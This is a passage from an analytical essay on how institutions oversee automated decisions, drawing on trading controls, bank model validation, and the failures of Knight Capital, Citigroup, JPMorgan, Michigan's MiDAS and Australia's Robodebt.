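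As some expected, human checking has fallen behind at TikTok, where each moderator now covers twice as many users as in 2024. But Catalini and colleagues predict a shortage of people able to check, whereas these platforms dismissed checkers they already had. TikTok's moderators still have enough working hours to glance at every automatic removal, so a lack of time did not force the company to leave so many unseen.

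The timing fits the third view better. Facebook hired thousands of reviewers after a public scandal, and TikTok was still adding EU moderators in the first year of the Digital Services Act. The later cuts are compatible with this view even though the Act was still in force, because the Act does not require platforms to employ a certain number of moderators. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* (2025) confirmed this in response to a question about TikTok. The Act also does not make platforms pay automatically for wrong removals, so they have little financial reason to keep the moderators who might prevent them.

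## Can checking a model replace checking its decisions? Trading and bank models

When TikTok's software wrongly removes a video, the loss falls mostly on the person who posted it. A trading firm bears the loss itself if its software buys the wrong shares, and it often learns within minutes how much the mistake has cost. This gives trading firms a strong reason to oversee their software well, but they don't have someone approve each order.

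Having a person approve each order from a trading algorithm would be far too slow. Suppose an algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second and a person needs five seconds to approve one. The firm would need 5,000 people approving orders at once throughout the trading day, and each order would reach the exchange five seconds late, by which time the price that prompted it may have changed. The firm instead checks the algorithm and sets automatic limits on what it can do. Banks take a similar approach to the models that estimate which borrowers will default or which payments are fraudulent.

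### What takes the place of approval

Two regulations set out most of these checks. The Market Access Rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange for themselves or their customers. RTS 6, a 2017 EU regulation, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm.

Under RTS 6, a firm must test an algorithm away from live markets before releasing it, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise its use. The firm then introduces the algorithm with caps on the number of securities it trades and the value of its orders. Once a year, the firm must also test whether its systems could cope with twice the busiest trading of the previous six months.

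Once the algorithm is running, software runs very simple checks on every order before it leaves the firm. The Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, whose price or size looks wrong, or that seem to be duplicates. RTS 6 requires similar limits, plus a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated trades until a person switches it back on. Traders distinguish between a hard block, which rejects the order, and a soft block, which shows a warning that a person can override.

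RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk team to monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of the event. The firm must also have a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. In Baum and Laux's terms, the people monitoring the trading operate a switch, while the gate is automatic.

Afterwards, surveillance software searches the records for signs of manipulation, such as spoofing, where a trader places orders and cancels them to move the price. Analysts investigate what it flags. RTS 6 requires a yearly validation report, which internal auditors examine and senior management approves. The Market Access Rule requires a yearly review and a certificate from the chief executive.

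| Check | When it happens | What the human work grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before release and after major changes | Algorithms and changes |
| Automatic limits | Before every order | Limits to set and adjust |
| Live monitoring and kill switch | During trading | Desks, markets and alerts |
| Surveillance | After trading | Alerts |
| Validation | Every year | Algorithms and systems |

Only the work that depends on alerts has to grow with the number of orders, and only if the software keeps flagging the same share of them. RTS 6 requires "a sufficient number of staff" with the right skills but lets the firm decide the number.

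### What a validator does

Banks call the people who test their models validators. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, was the main US guidance on their work for 15 years. It divided validation into examining whether a model's design makes sense, monitoring whether the model still suits the bank's customers and markets, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Validators should not have built the model or have a stake in whether it passes, and they need enough influence to get it changed.

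Comparing a model's predictions with outcomes lets a validator test a very large number of decisions at once, without reading individual borrowers' files. If a model gives each of 50,000 borrowers a 2 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, the bank should expect about 1,000 defaults. If borrowers default independently of one another, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 60, so 1,300 defaults would mean that the model was too optimistic or that the economy had worsened.

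The test also gets better as volume grows. A bank with only 500 borrowers would expect ten defaults, and 13 could easily be bad luck. The larger bank can detect the same 30 per cent error with no more work.

But the bank sees outcomes only for the loans it makes. If the model wrongly refuses someone who would have repaid, the bank may never discover the mistake. A model that is too harsh on one group of borrowers and too lenient on another may also predict the total number of defaults correctly because the errors cancel out, so validators have to test the groups separately.

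### How many models each validator has

The amount of work depends on a formula much like the one for reviewing decisions:

validation hours a year = number of models × validations per model per year × hours per validation

The hours needed to validate a model don't depend on how many decisions it makes. If a bank's card customers make ten times as many payments and the same fraud model scores them all, the bank can keep the same validators, so its oversight elasticity is zero. If the bank builds 10 per cent more models, it needs 10 per cent more validation hours, assuming it tests the new ones as often and as thoroughly as the old.

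Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025) surveyed 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa about their models and staff. Deloitte reported staff numbers only in ranges, so the number of models per validator is a rough estimate.

| Size of bank | Average number of models | Validators at a typical bank | Models per validator |
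|---|---|---|---|
| Small (assets under €30 billion) | 58 | 10 or fewer | At least 6 |
| Medium (€30–100 billion) | 132 | 10 or fewer | At least 13 |
| Large (over €100 billion) | 365 | 20–50 | 7–18 |

These averages leave out the largest inventories. Six large banks had between 1,205 and 3,774 models each. *Model Risk*, a summary of Risk.net's 2026 study of 44 banks, puts one US bank's inventory at between 2,500 and 4,999. In its 2024 survey, the trade association RMA found that banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 validators. A bank with 115 validators and between 2,500 and 4,999 models would have between 22 and 43 models per validator.

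According to Deloitte, banks validate 39 per cent of their models every year and 35 per cent every two or three years. They validate the rest every five years, only once or never. For a bank with 365 models, this comes to roughly 185 to 225 validations a year. With 20 to 50 validators, each validation gets about four to twelve weeks of one person's time.

If the model makes a million decisions between validations, a validation lasting four to twelve weeks takes roughly 0.6 to 1.7 seconds per decision. Cigna's doctors spent a similar amount of time on each denial, an average of 1.2 seconds. But the validator can spend the whole four to twelve weeks examining the assumptions and data that the million decisions share, while a doctor can't learn anything about the patient or the algorithm in 1.2 seconds with one claim.

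One missed flaw in a model can affect every decision made with it, so a bank should test a model more thoroughly as more depends on it. Most banks sort models into tiers by risk, and a model whose loan portfolio has grown may move up a tier and get more frequent validation. Validation labour can then rise with the volume of decisions, but in occasional steps and by much less than the volume.

### Whether validators keep pace with models

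Banks with more models tend to have more people checking them. *The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023), which covered 53 firms, found that a firm's assets, number of models and number of model risk staff corresponded closely. The survey compared different firms at one time, so it doesn't show that a firm hires more validators when its own number of models grows.

The trend is less reassuring. In McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, European banks reported that validations had risen by more than 10 per cent in a year, and about 80 per cent expected more models to need validation the following year. Risk.net, in a separate study, describes model risk teams as taking on more AI work with flat resources. If validations rose by 10 per cent and staff hours stayed the same, the time for each validation would fall by about 9 per cent.

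Deloitte's survey results on the workload are more mixed. The summary describes model inventories as stable since 2023, but the detailed results show slight decreases at small and medium banks and a large increase at large ones. Banks also define models differently, and some of the growth may come from listing models they already had.

Banks say they are short of staff. In RMA (2024), the largest banks wanted 18 more validators on average, an increase of 16 per cent. RMA has since become ProSight through a merger, and in the latest edition of the survey, ProSight (2026), respondents at banks of every size said they lacked the staff to work as they would ideally like. These respondents work in or near model risk, and managers rarely report that their own department is overstaffed. A gap of 16 per cent is also small compared with the changes in content moderation, where TikTok cut two-fifths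 of its EU moderators in two years.

Some of the shortage may come from how banks use the people they have. In Risk.net's *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, banks complained of using scarce resources to validate models of limited importance. About 30 per cent of the institutions in ProSight's survey did not validate their lowest-risk models. That can be sensible if the models are low-risk, but a bank that never tests them has to trust its original risk rating.

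Automation could also help. McKinsey, which sells advice on the subject, estimates that it can cut validation time by 30 to 50 per cent. If every validation became that much quicker, the same staff could handle 10 per cent more validations each year for about four to seven years. But in a Deloitte survey of banks, 36 per cent said automation had had no effect on efficiency and 48 per cent said it had had no effect on accuracy. Only 26 per cent said it had made validation significantly more efficient.

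### Expertise

Hiring more validators is hard partly because the work requires someone who could have built the model. Cost was the most common barrier to expanding validation in both RMA's 2024 survey and ProSight's, at 69 per cent, but more than half of respondents also named a lack of talent. Banks also employ people with these skills to develop models, and the median in RMA's 2022 data was two developers for every validator.

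A validator who knows credit models may know little about money laundering. Only 40 per cent of Deloitte's respondents had dedicated staff with the expertise to validate models that detect financial crime. Three-quarters of banks assigned less than 5 per cent of their validation staff to AI models, which is fewer than two people at a bank with 35 validators.

Models bought from vendors present a different problem, because the people who understand them work for another company. Only 2 per cent of ProSight's respondents said that vendors explain the hidden parts of their models very or extremely well. Yet 96 per cent said they had not dropped any vendors over model risk failings in the past three years.

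Trading firms have a similar gap between the people who build algorithms and those who check them. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed algorithmic trading controls in 2025 and found that compliance teams at some firms lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the people running the algorithms. Such a team may be fully staffed and sign every report on time, but still depend on the developers to tell it whether anything is wrong.

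### What the new US guidance changed

In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the old guidance, banks were supposed to review every model at least once a year to check whether it was working and they had validated it well enough. This review was less than a full validation, but it created work for each model, however minor.

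SR 26-2 has no yearly minimum. The timing and depth of validation now depend on the model's purpose, its method, how often it changes and practical constraints. A bank should look hardest at material models, meaning those that serve an important purpose or affect a large amount of business. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for signs that it has become more important.

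The new definition of a model is also narrower, covering only "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already told smaller banks that they did not have to validate models every year, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*.

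The change that may matter most for staffing is that the Federal Reserve and the other agencies now say failing to follow SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. If staffing depends on legal pressure, US banks should now validate fewer minor models and hire fewer validators than they otherwise would, but if it depends on the number of models, the new guidance should make little difference. ProSight carried out its 2026 survey before the change, so its next survey will be the first real test of which factor drives staffing.

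A bank could also keep all its validators and have them spend more time on the important models, which would be better than testing every spreadsheet once a year. A fall in the number of validations would not by itself mean that oversight was weaker, and oversight could change even if the number stayed constant.

### AI outside the inventory

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for them. SR 26-2 does cover older kinds of AI, such as machine-learning models that score loan applications.

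Many banks had already begun to treat AI systems separately from other models, and how a bank classifies a system can affect whether it is tested. In ProSight's survey, 59 per cent of respondents said their institution recorded AI systems in a different inventory from other models, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. For systems in the separate inventory, 42 per cent said they never validated them and 38 per cent did so only sometimes, but where banks classified an AI system as a model, 87 per cent validated it at least sometimes.

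Instead, banks rely on people to check what the AI produces. Human review was the most common control in the survey, at 71 per cent. Far fewer banks tested whether outputs were reasonable (22 per cent) or measured how often the AI made things up (10 per cent). Banks are reversing their approach to earlier models and going back to checking individual outputs. That labour has to grow with volume, and they are adopting software that can produce enormous numbers of outputs.

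A bank can compare a loan-default model's estimates with what borrowers later did. But when a generative model summarises a customer's complaint, there is usually no outcome to compare with the summary, so somebody has to read both the complaint and the summary. The same generative model may also do dozens of jobs across the bank, and its supplier may update it at any time.

For now the volumes may be manageable, since only 11 per cent of ProSight's respondents said their institutions used AI agents. But only one in five banks in Risk.net's study used tools to formally monitor how well human review works, according to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. Four of the six global banks that answered did so, tracking measures such as how many errors reviewers detected.

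In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave US bank examiners a framework for assessing AI, which it renames "super intelligence" following an executive order. The OCC wants examiners to pay more attention to what a system can do than to how sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

The OCC's non-binding framework suggests that banks may adjust human involvement to a system's "operating volume", among other factors, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank could take this as a reason to hire more reviewers as volume rises, or as permission to stop approving every output and monitor the system instead.

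### Knight Capital: nobody had connected the limit

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, the loss stemmed from a routine software update. Knight had put new code on its order router, a program that breaks up customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers.

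On that server, a setting intended for the new feature switched on an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. But Knight had since moved the code that tracked how much of an order had been filled and had never retested the function, so it kept sending orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second.

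In the hour and a half before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Once trading began, employees tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers go wrong as well. They had no written procedure for such an emergency.

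More people watching screens would have made little difference. A second technician could have prevented the loss by spending a few minutes checking the update, but Knight's procedures did not require one. The main fault was missing controls. Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those coming in. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the system that sent the orders. The router built up positions worth about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped it almost immediately.

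A yearly validation would probably have missed the problem too, because Knight introduced it only days before the loss. Software that changes often has to be checked each time it changes. Knight's router followed fixed instructions instead of estimating anything, so it would probably not count as a model under SR 26-2, though the Market Access Rule would still apply. Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under that rule, with a penalty of $12 million.

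### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one window

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered the figure in the quantity field by mistake, creating a basket worth $444 billion. According to notices published by the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority in May 2024, the bank's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares gradually over the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion worth on European exchanges by the time the trader cancelled the order.

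The trader had seen a warning window with 711 messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling down. Formally, a qualified person had reviewed and approved the order, but the screen made it easy to do so without learning that the order was over 7,000 times too large.

The trader did ignore alerts, but the bank had presented them in a way that encouraged this. The underlying fault was that the bank had no hard block to reject the whole basket because of its size. Such a block would have been more effective than the 711 messages. The regulators also found that the bank's live monitoring was too slow to escalate the alerts it received. Faster or additional monitoring staff might have reduced the damage, but $189 billion of shares should never have reached the algorithm. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two UK regulators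 fined it £61.6 million.

### JPMorgan: surveillance without the data

In March 2024, the OCC and the Federal Reserve fined JPMorgan about $348 million for gaps in its trade surveillance that had lasted for years. The OCC found that the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 trading venues around the world.

According to a May 2024 order from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, JPMorgan's securities business left billions of order messages on one exchange out of its surveillance system between 2014 and 2021. Most of the messages came from three large algorithmic trading firms that used the bank's access to the exchange.

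The surveillance system could not raise alerts about orders it never received, so nobody had ignored an alert, and doubling the team of analysts would not have uncovered any suspicious orders in the missing data. The bank lacked a control to confirm that the data was complete, such as comparing the number of messages the exchange had recorded with the number that reached the surveillance system. A computer can make that comparison every night, but a person has to think of setting it up and then act when the numbers differ.

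The gap would also have made a team of any size look better able to cope, because an analyst's workload depends on the number of alerts and billions of messages were left out. Analysts could have reviewed every alert while surveillance covered almost none of the trading on some venues.

### When checking the model is enough

None of the three failures came mainly from too few people reviewing individual decisions. That supports the view that a small team can oversee a very large number of decisions if the limits work and someone tests them. But the team also has to find missing controls before they cause a failure, and each of these large, closely regulated firms lacked one that seems obvious in hindsight.

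How soon a mistake becomes visible and who pays for it matter a great deal. Knight discovered its error within the hour because it was losing its own money, and it needed $400 million from outside investors to survive. JPMorgan's missing data caused the bank no trading loss, and the gap on the one exchange lasted about seven years. If any of the unmonitored orders were manipulative, the cost fell on other traders, who couldn't have known that the bank wasn't monitoring them.

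Checking the model can therefore replace checking its decisions when mistakes quickly show up as losses that the firm can measure and must bear. Trading orders usually meet these conditions, but the firm still needs automatic limits, because Knight's losses grew faster than people could understand them. Fraud models meet the conditions only in part. A bank that has to refund a stolen payment soon learns that its model missed the theft, but it may not learn that the model blocked a genuine payment, because the customer may just use another card.

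Loan models are harder to check because defaults can take years to appear, and wrongful refusals may never appear at all. A bank could obtain some of this evidence by lending to a small random sample of the people its model would refuse and seeing how many repaid. If it made 1,000 such loans of $5,000 each, and 10 per cent of the borrowers defaulted and repaid nothing, it would lose $500,000 before counting the interest from the rest. It would learn how many good borrowers it was turning away, but much of the benefit would go to those borrowers, so a bank that considers only its own profit may decide the test isn't worth the money.

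## What happens when human review is cut? Benefits decisions

Unlike a bank, which loses interest when it turns away a good borrower, a benefits agency may collect money from its mistakes, because many people pay wrongful demands or never object to them. A year after Michigan let software decide who had committed benefit fraud, the state's fund of penalties and interest had grown from $3 million to more than $69 million, according to *Automated Stategraft*, a case study by Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused.

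Michigan and Australia both removed most of the human checks that used to come before a demand to repay benefits. Each later had to review its decisions, so their mistakes are better documented than those of most platforms or insurers.

### How an agency decides that someone owes money

People who receive unemployment benefit report their earnings each week or fortnight, and the payment shrinks as their earnings rise. The agency later compares these reports with employers' records. A mismatch is only a reason to look further, because employers often report a total for a quarter or a year, while the benefit is calculated for each week or fortnight. Someone has to find out when the person earned the money before the agency can establish a debt. Fraud also requires evidence that the person meant to deceive the agency.

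*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes how officials used to check income mismatches by hand. Data matching found roughly 300,000 mismatches a year. The Department of Human Services ranked them by risk and gave the top 20,000 or so to compliance officers, who contacted the person if necessary and asked for payslips. If the payslips did not settle the matter, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, then entered the earnings for each fortnight into a calculator. Officers could spread a yearly total evenly across the period only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures.

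Officials therefore looked at about 7 per cent of the mismatches, including every one that led to a debt. The department did not investigate the other 280,000 because doing so by hand cost too much.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost about $47 million. The state's technology department said it was designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). Kohl writes that the state laid off many of the agency's staff in favour of computerised processes. In under two years, MiDAS decided more fraud cases than the agency had handled in either of the two previous decades. The elasticity of staffing with respect to decision volume was therefore negative, but its size is unknown because Kohl gives no headcount.

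MiDAS looked for mismatches between people's claims and employers' wage reports. When an employer had reported only a quarterly total, the agency spread it evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims $300 a week for the other seven. Averaging makes it look as though she earned about $460 a week all quarter, including the seven weeks for which she reported no wages. State law at the time added a penalty of four times the benefits, so she would owe the $2,100 she received plus $8,400, or $10,500 before interest. Many notices went to old addresses, and a finding became final if the person did not appeal within 30 days.

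In August 2015, the agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases alone, and it then reviewed its past fraud decisions. Associated Press (2017) reported early results for fully automatic findings, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported them for cases with some staff involvement. The final figures, which cover people who had not appealed, are in the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

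| Who made the original finding | Stage of the review | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Early | 22,427 | 93% |
| Software, with some staff involvement | Early | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Software alone | Final | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | Final | 22,589 | 44% |

Findings that an employee had handled were about half as likely to be reversed, but the agency still had to withdraw nearly half of them. Its reasons suggest why employee involvement had helped so little. In 72 per cent of the early reversals among the staff cases, the reason was the averaging of quarterly wages, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. An investigator who followed the agency's practice would have repeated the software's mistake. All the other reasons together account for reversals in only 13 per cent of the staff cases.

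Some of the remaining errors came from reviews that weren't thorough enough. In about 1,000 of the staff cases, the agency reversed the finding after it managed to contact the claimant and learned something new. Automation bias may have contributed too, but these figures can't separate its effect from that of bad instructions or a lack of time.

The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, because nobody assigned cases to them at random. If the cases that reached investigators had stronger evidence of fraud to begin with, those findings would have held up better even if the investigators had added nothing. The reversal rate also varied a good deal among the automatic findings. Assuming that the first 22,427 automatic findings were among the final 40,195, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the rest, 19 percentage points less than in the first batch.

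The figures could equally understate what the investigators achieved, since the review covered only cases that ended in a finding of fraud. If the investigators started with accusations as inaccurate as the software's, with 85 wrong out of every 100, they would have had to drop 73 of the 85 wrong accusations and keep all 15 of the right ones to reach a reversal rate of 44 per cent. The review would not include those 73 people.

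A person whose fraud finding was reversed may still have owed money. The agency said that in most of the cases it reversed, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to obtain. Sending a random half of the software's accusations to investigators and counting the ones they dropped would have measured the value of human review much better than the reversals do.

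### Australia's Robodebt

In July 2015, a month before Michigan gave up automatic fraud decisions, Australia's Department of Human Services began to accept employers' yearly pay totals as enough evidence to raise a debt. Department staff at first applied the new method by hand, to about 100,000 mismatches. The online version of the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, was fully operating from September 2016. The department sent 20,000 notices a week and planned about 783,000 reviews in a year, 39 times as many as before, which would have required about 39 times as many compliance officers under the old process.

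The government did not intend to hire these staff. A Royal Commission later investigated the scheme, and its overview chapter, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes cutting staff involvement as "critical to achieving the predicted savings". The software sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or correct the employer's income figure online. If they did not reply or could not explain the difference, the software averaged the income over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and raised a debt.

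Suppose a man spends half the year unemployed, on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. He correctly reports no earnings while on benefit. The software divides his A$26,000 earnings for the year by 26 and treats the result, A$1,000, as his earnings in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates that he was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this produces a false debt of A$5,850, to which the scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty.

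Replying did not always help, because some people confirmed the yearly total, which was correct, without knowing that the software would then spread it evenly. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. Glenn notes that averaging favoured some people and overstated the debts of others. One woman with several casual jobs received a demand for A$4,386.09, which an employee reduced to A$507.55 after reassessing it.

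The larger volume also brought in weaker cases, many of which officials would previously have left alone. Officers had previously taken the 20,000 mismatches most likely to involve an overpayment, and the Commission thought these had probably already yielded most of the money owed. The Register's *Oz senate committee says 'robo-debt' program was 'set up to fail'* (2017) reported that the scheme recovered A$24 million in its first six months, against a target of A$300 million for the year.

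The department denied that it had cut the relevant staff. Jason McNamara, a manager there, told a Senate hearing that in compliance it was "very much the opposite", according to The Canberra Times' *DHS resists calls to restore staff to robo-debt program in Senate hearing*. This may be true, since the department recruited people and moved others to support the rollout, but these employees mostly helped people who were already dealing with a letter or a debt. McNamara also argued that an officer given wrong information would reach a wrong result too. Under the old process, however, an officer could demand an employer's records when a person's own information was missing or wrong.

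A few people who examined the system as a whole did find the fault. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but officials neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. In the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation, Glenn examined the software's business rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate, based on the information the department had. But the business rules did not match the law, so a calculation that followed them correctly could still be wrong.

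This is a problem for the view that a few overseers are enough. A few hours of legal work in 2014 identified the main flaw before the first notice went out, as that view predicts, but the lawyers could not stop the scheme. It continued until November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income, shortly before the Federal Court declared such a debt invalid. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion.

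According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. Staff had also used averaging to raise debts in the manual phase, so having people involved did not by itself make the method sound. But everyone who replied during that phase spoke to an officer, who could listen to an explanation and help with the figures.

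### Who did the checking instead

Glenn concluded that Robodebt had shifted "complex fact finding and data entry" from the department to individuals. Individuals were less able to do this work because an officer could compel an employer to produce payroll records, whereas a former employee could only ask, and some employers had closed. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, yet it sent letters asking about jobs from up to five years earlier.

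If the 20,000 people who received a notice each week spent an average of one hour on it, they did as much work as about 530 full-time officials. The actual average is unknown, and in the department's 2015 pilot only 40 per cent of people made contact. Others spent much longer. One man who complained to the Ombudsman spent about 97 minutes on three phone calls over a debt of A$92.28, visited a service centre and tried several times to use a website that kept crashing. The department removed the debt after he told it what he had earned. A compliance officer could have asked him for that information at the start.

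The department still had to handle some of the work by phone, although it had deliberately left its compliance team's number off the letters. The Commission found that the online system's failure forced the department to bring in many temporary and agency workers to deal with enquiries. Agency staff were due to start in compliance in early 2018, in what the department called a "temporary surge", according to a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes short-term employees who lacked the expertise to handle the enquiries.

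The department paid two agencies A$455 million in 2017–18 as it outsourced many compliance roles, according to The Canberra Times' *DHS outsources $881 million worth of public service jobs*. It spent a further A$425 million on call centre contracts the next year. These contracts show how a department can shrink its own payroll without reducing the human work it needs. They covered more than Robodebt, so their totals don't measure the cost of cleaning up after it.

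Complaint numbers were a poor guide to the scale of the problem. The Ombudsman received 241 complaints about the online system between November 2016 and January 2017, when the department was sending 20,000 notices a week. Contacts about Centrelink, the department's benefits programme, rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. The complaints that the department itself recorded amounted to less than 1 per cent of letters sent. Glenn suggested that it had resolved many problems by reassessing the debt, without recording them as complaints. More than two years later, Manthorpe (2019) reported in *Inquiry into Centrelink's compliance program* that the Ombudsman's office was still receiving complaints about data-matched debts.

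Appeals missed even more errors in Michigan. They resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases, while 62,784 went unappealed. The final review reversed about 44,000 of the unappealed findings, or about nine for every case resolved on appeal. The state auditor found that when people did appeal computer-determined fraud findings, only 8 per cent were upheld. Judging MiDAS by the number of appeals would therefore have made it look much more accurate than it was.

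In Australia, successful appeals corrected individual debts but not the system that produced them. Several tribunal members set debts aside because averaged income could not prove what someone had earned. The department did not appeal these decisions to a higher level, where a ruling could have settled the question. It recalculated those debts and kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so others with the same problem could not easily learn of them.

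Lawyers and volunteers also did part of the checking. Law students at a workers' rights clinic helped Kohl expose Michigan's false findings and prepare legal arguments for the accused. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the Australian government consider the role of legal aid commissions and community legal centres when it next reviewed their funding.

### Letting software approve and people refuse

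An agency can save labour without making automatic accusations if its software can only approve claims and employees make all other decisions. Suppose it receives 100,000 claims and the software approves the 80,000 clearest. Employees decide the other 20,000, a fifth of the original work. If 1 per cent of the automatic approvals are wrong, 800 people receive money they should not have. The agency bears that loss and can estimate it by auditing a sample of the approvals, so it has a reason to improve the software and the means to do so.

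When pandemic protections ended in 2023, US states had to recheck the eligibility of everyone on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Under federal rules, a state first tries to renew a person's cover using data it can already obtain, such as wage records. If the data confirm that the person qualifies, they stay covered without filling in a form. Otherwise, the state has to ask them for more information before it can end their cover.

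The health policy organisation KFF counted about 56 million renewals by September 2024. Around 61 per cent were automatic, so some 34 million people kept their insurance without having to prove anything. But about 25 million people lost cover, 69 per cent of them for procedural reasons such as an unreturned form. Neither software nor an employee had established that these people, about 17 million in all, no longer qualified. As with Robodebt, the state decided against people because they had not responded.

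Mistakes in the approval step can also cause refusals. In 2023, federal officials found that about 30 states had set up automatic renewal to assess whole households instead of individuals, so children who qualified could lose cover because the data did not confirm a parent's eligibility. The states had to restore cover to nearly 500,000 people. Automating approvals spared tens of millions of people paperwork, but those who were not approved automatically were protected only where someone reviewed their cases.

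Cigna's system formally divided the work in the same way. In its public response to the 2023 investigation, the company said that the software did simple code-matching, reviewed claims only after treatment and paid the vast majority automatically. But doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial, which left no time to consider whether an unusual claim was justified, so claims the software did not approve were in practice refused. If denials were challenged as rarely as Cigna expected, about 285,000 of those recorded in those two months of 2022 would have gone uncontested.

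Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, began a similar arrangement in January 2026. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model covers six states and a short list of treatments that the government considers prone to overuse, including skin substitutes and some knee operations. Private companies use AI and other software to screen doctors' requests. The software can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician with relevant expertise may decide that a request does not meet Medicare's rules. A doctor whose request fails can resubmit it with more evidence, which moves some of the work to the doctor's office.

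The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for treatment, although their payment also depends on quality measures. As in the hiring model, the payment may affect what reviewers look for. The most useful figures on WISeR would be the time clinicians spend on each refusal and the share of refusals overturned because of later evidence.

### After the scandals

Michigan brought employees back into fraud decisions. In autumn 2015 the agency told reporters that employees would double-check MiDAS's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). By 2017 it said that only trained staff decided fraud cases. It also set up an investigations division. State legislators passed a bill to bar fraud findings based solely on computer-identified mismatches, and cut the fraud penalty from 400 to 100 per cent.

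Service was slower to recover. Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020) reported on an audit of 311,186 calls from 2018 and 2019, which found that the agency still had trouble answering its phones. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) described a new fraud bureau, whose crackdown had led to charges against 162 people and 90 convictions. These criminal cases needed much stronger evidence than MiDAS's findings, but they give an idea of how few accusations an agency makes when people have to prove each one.

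Michigan refunded more than $20.8 million after its review. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in 2024. The state hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS, with a target of 2025. Any software it uses in 2026 must comply with federal guidance from November 2023 that, as Kohl describes it, prevents states from making such determinations automatically without human review. The guidance puts a person back into each decision, but the 44 per cent reversal rate among investigators' cases is a reason to ask what that person checks.

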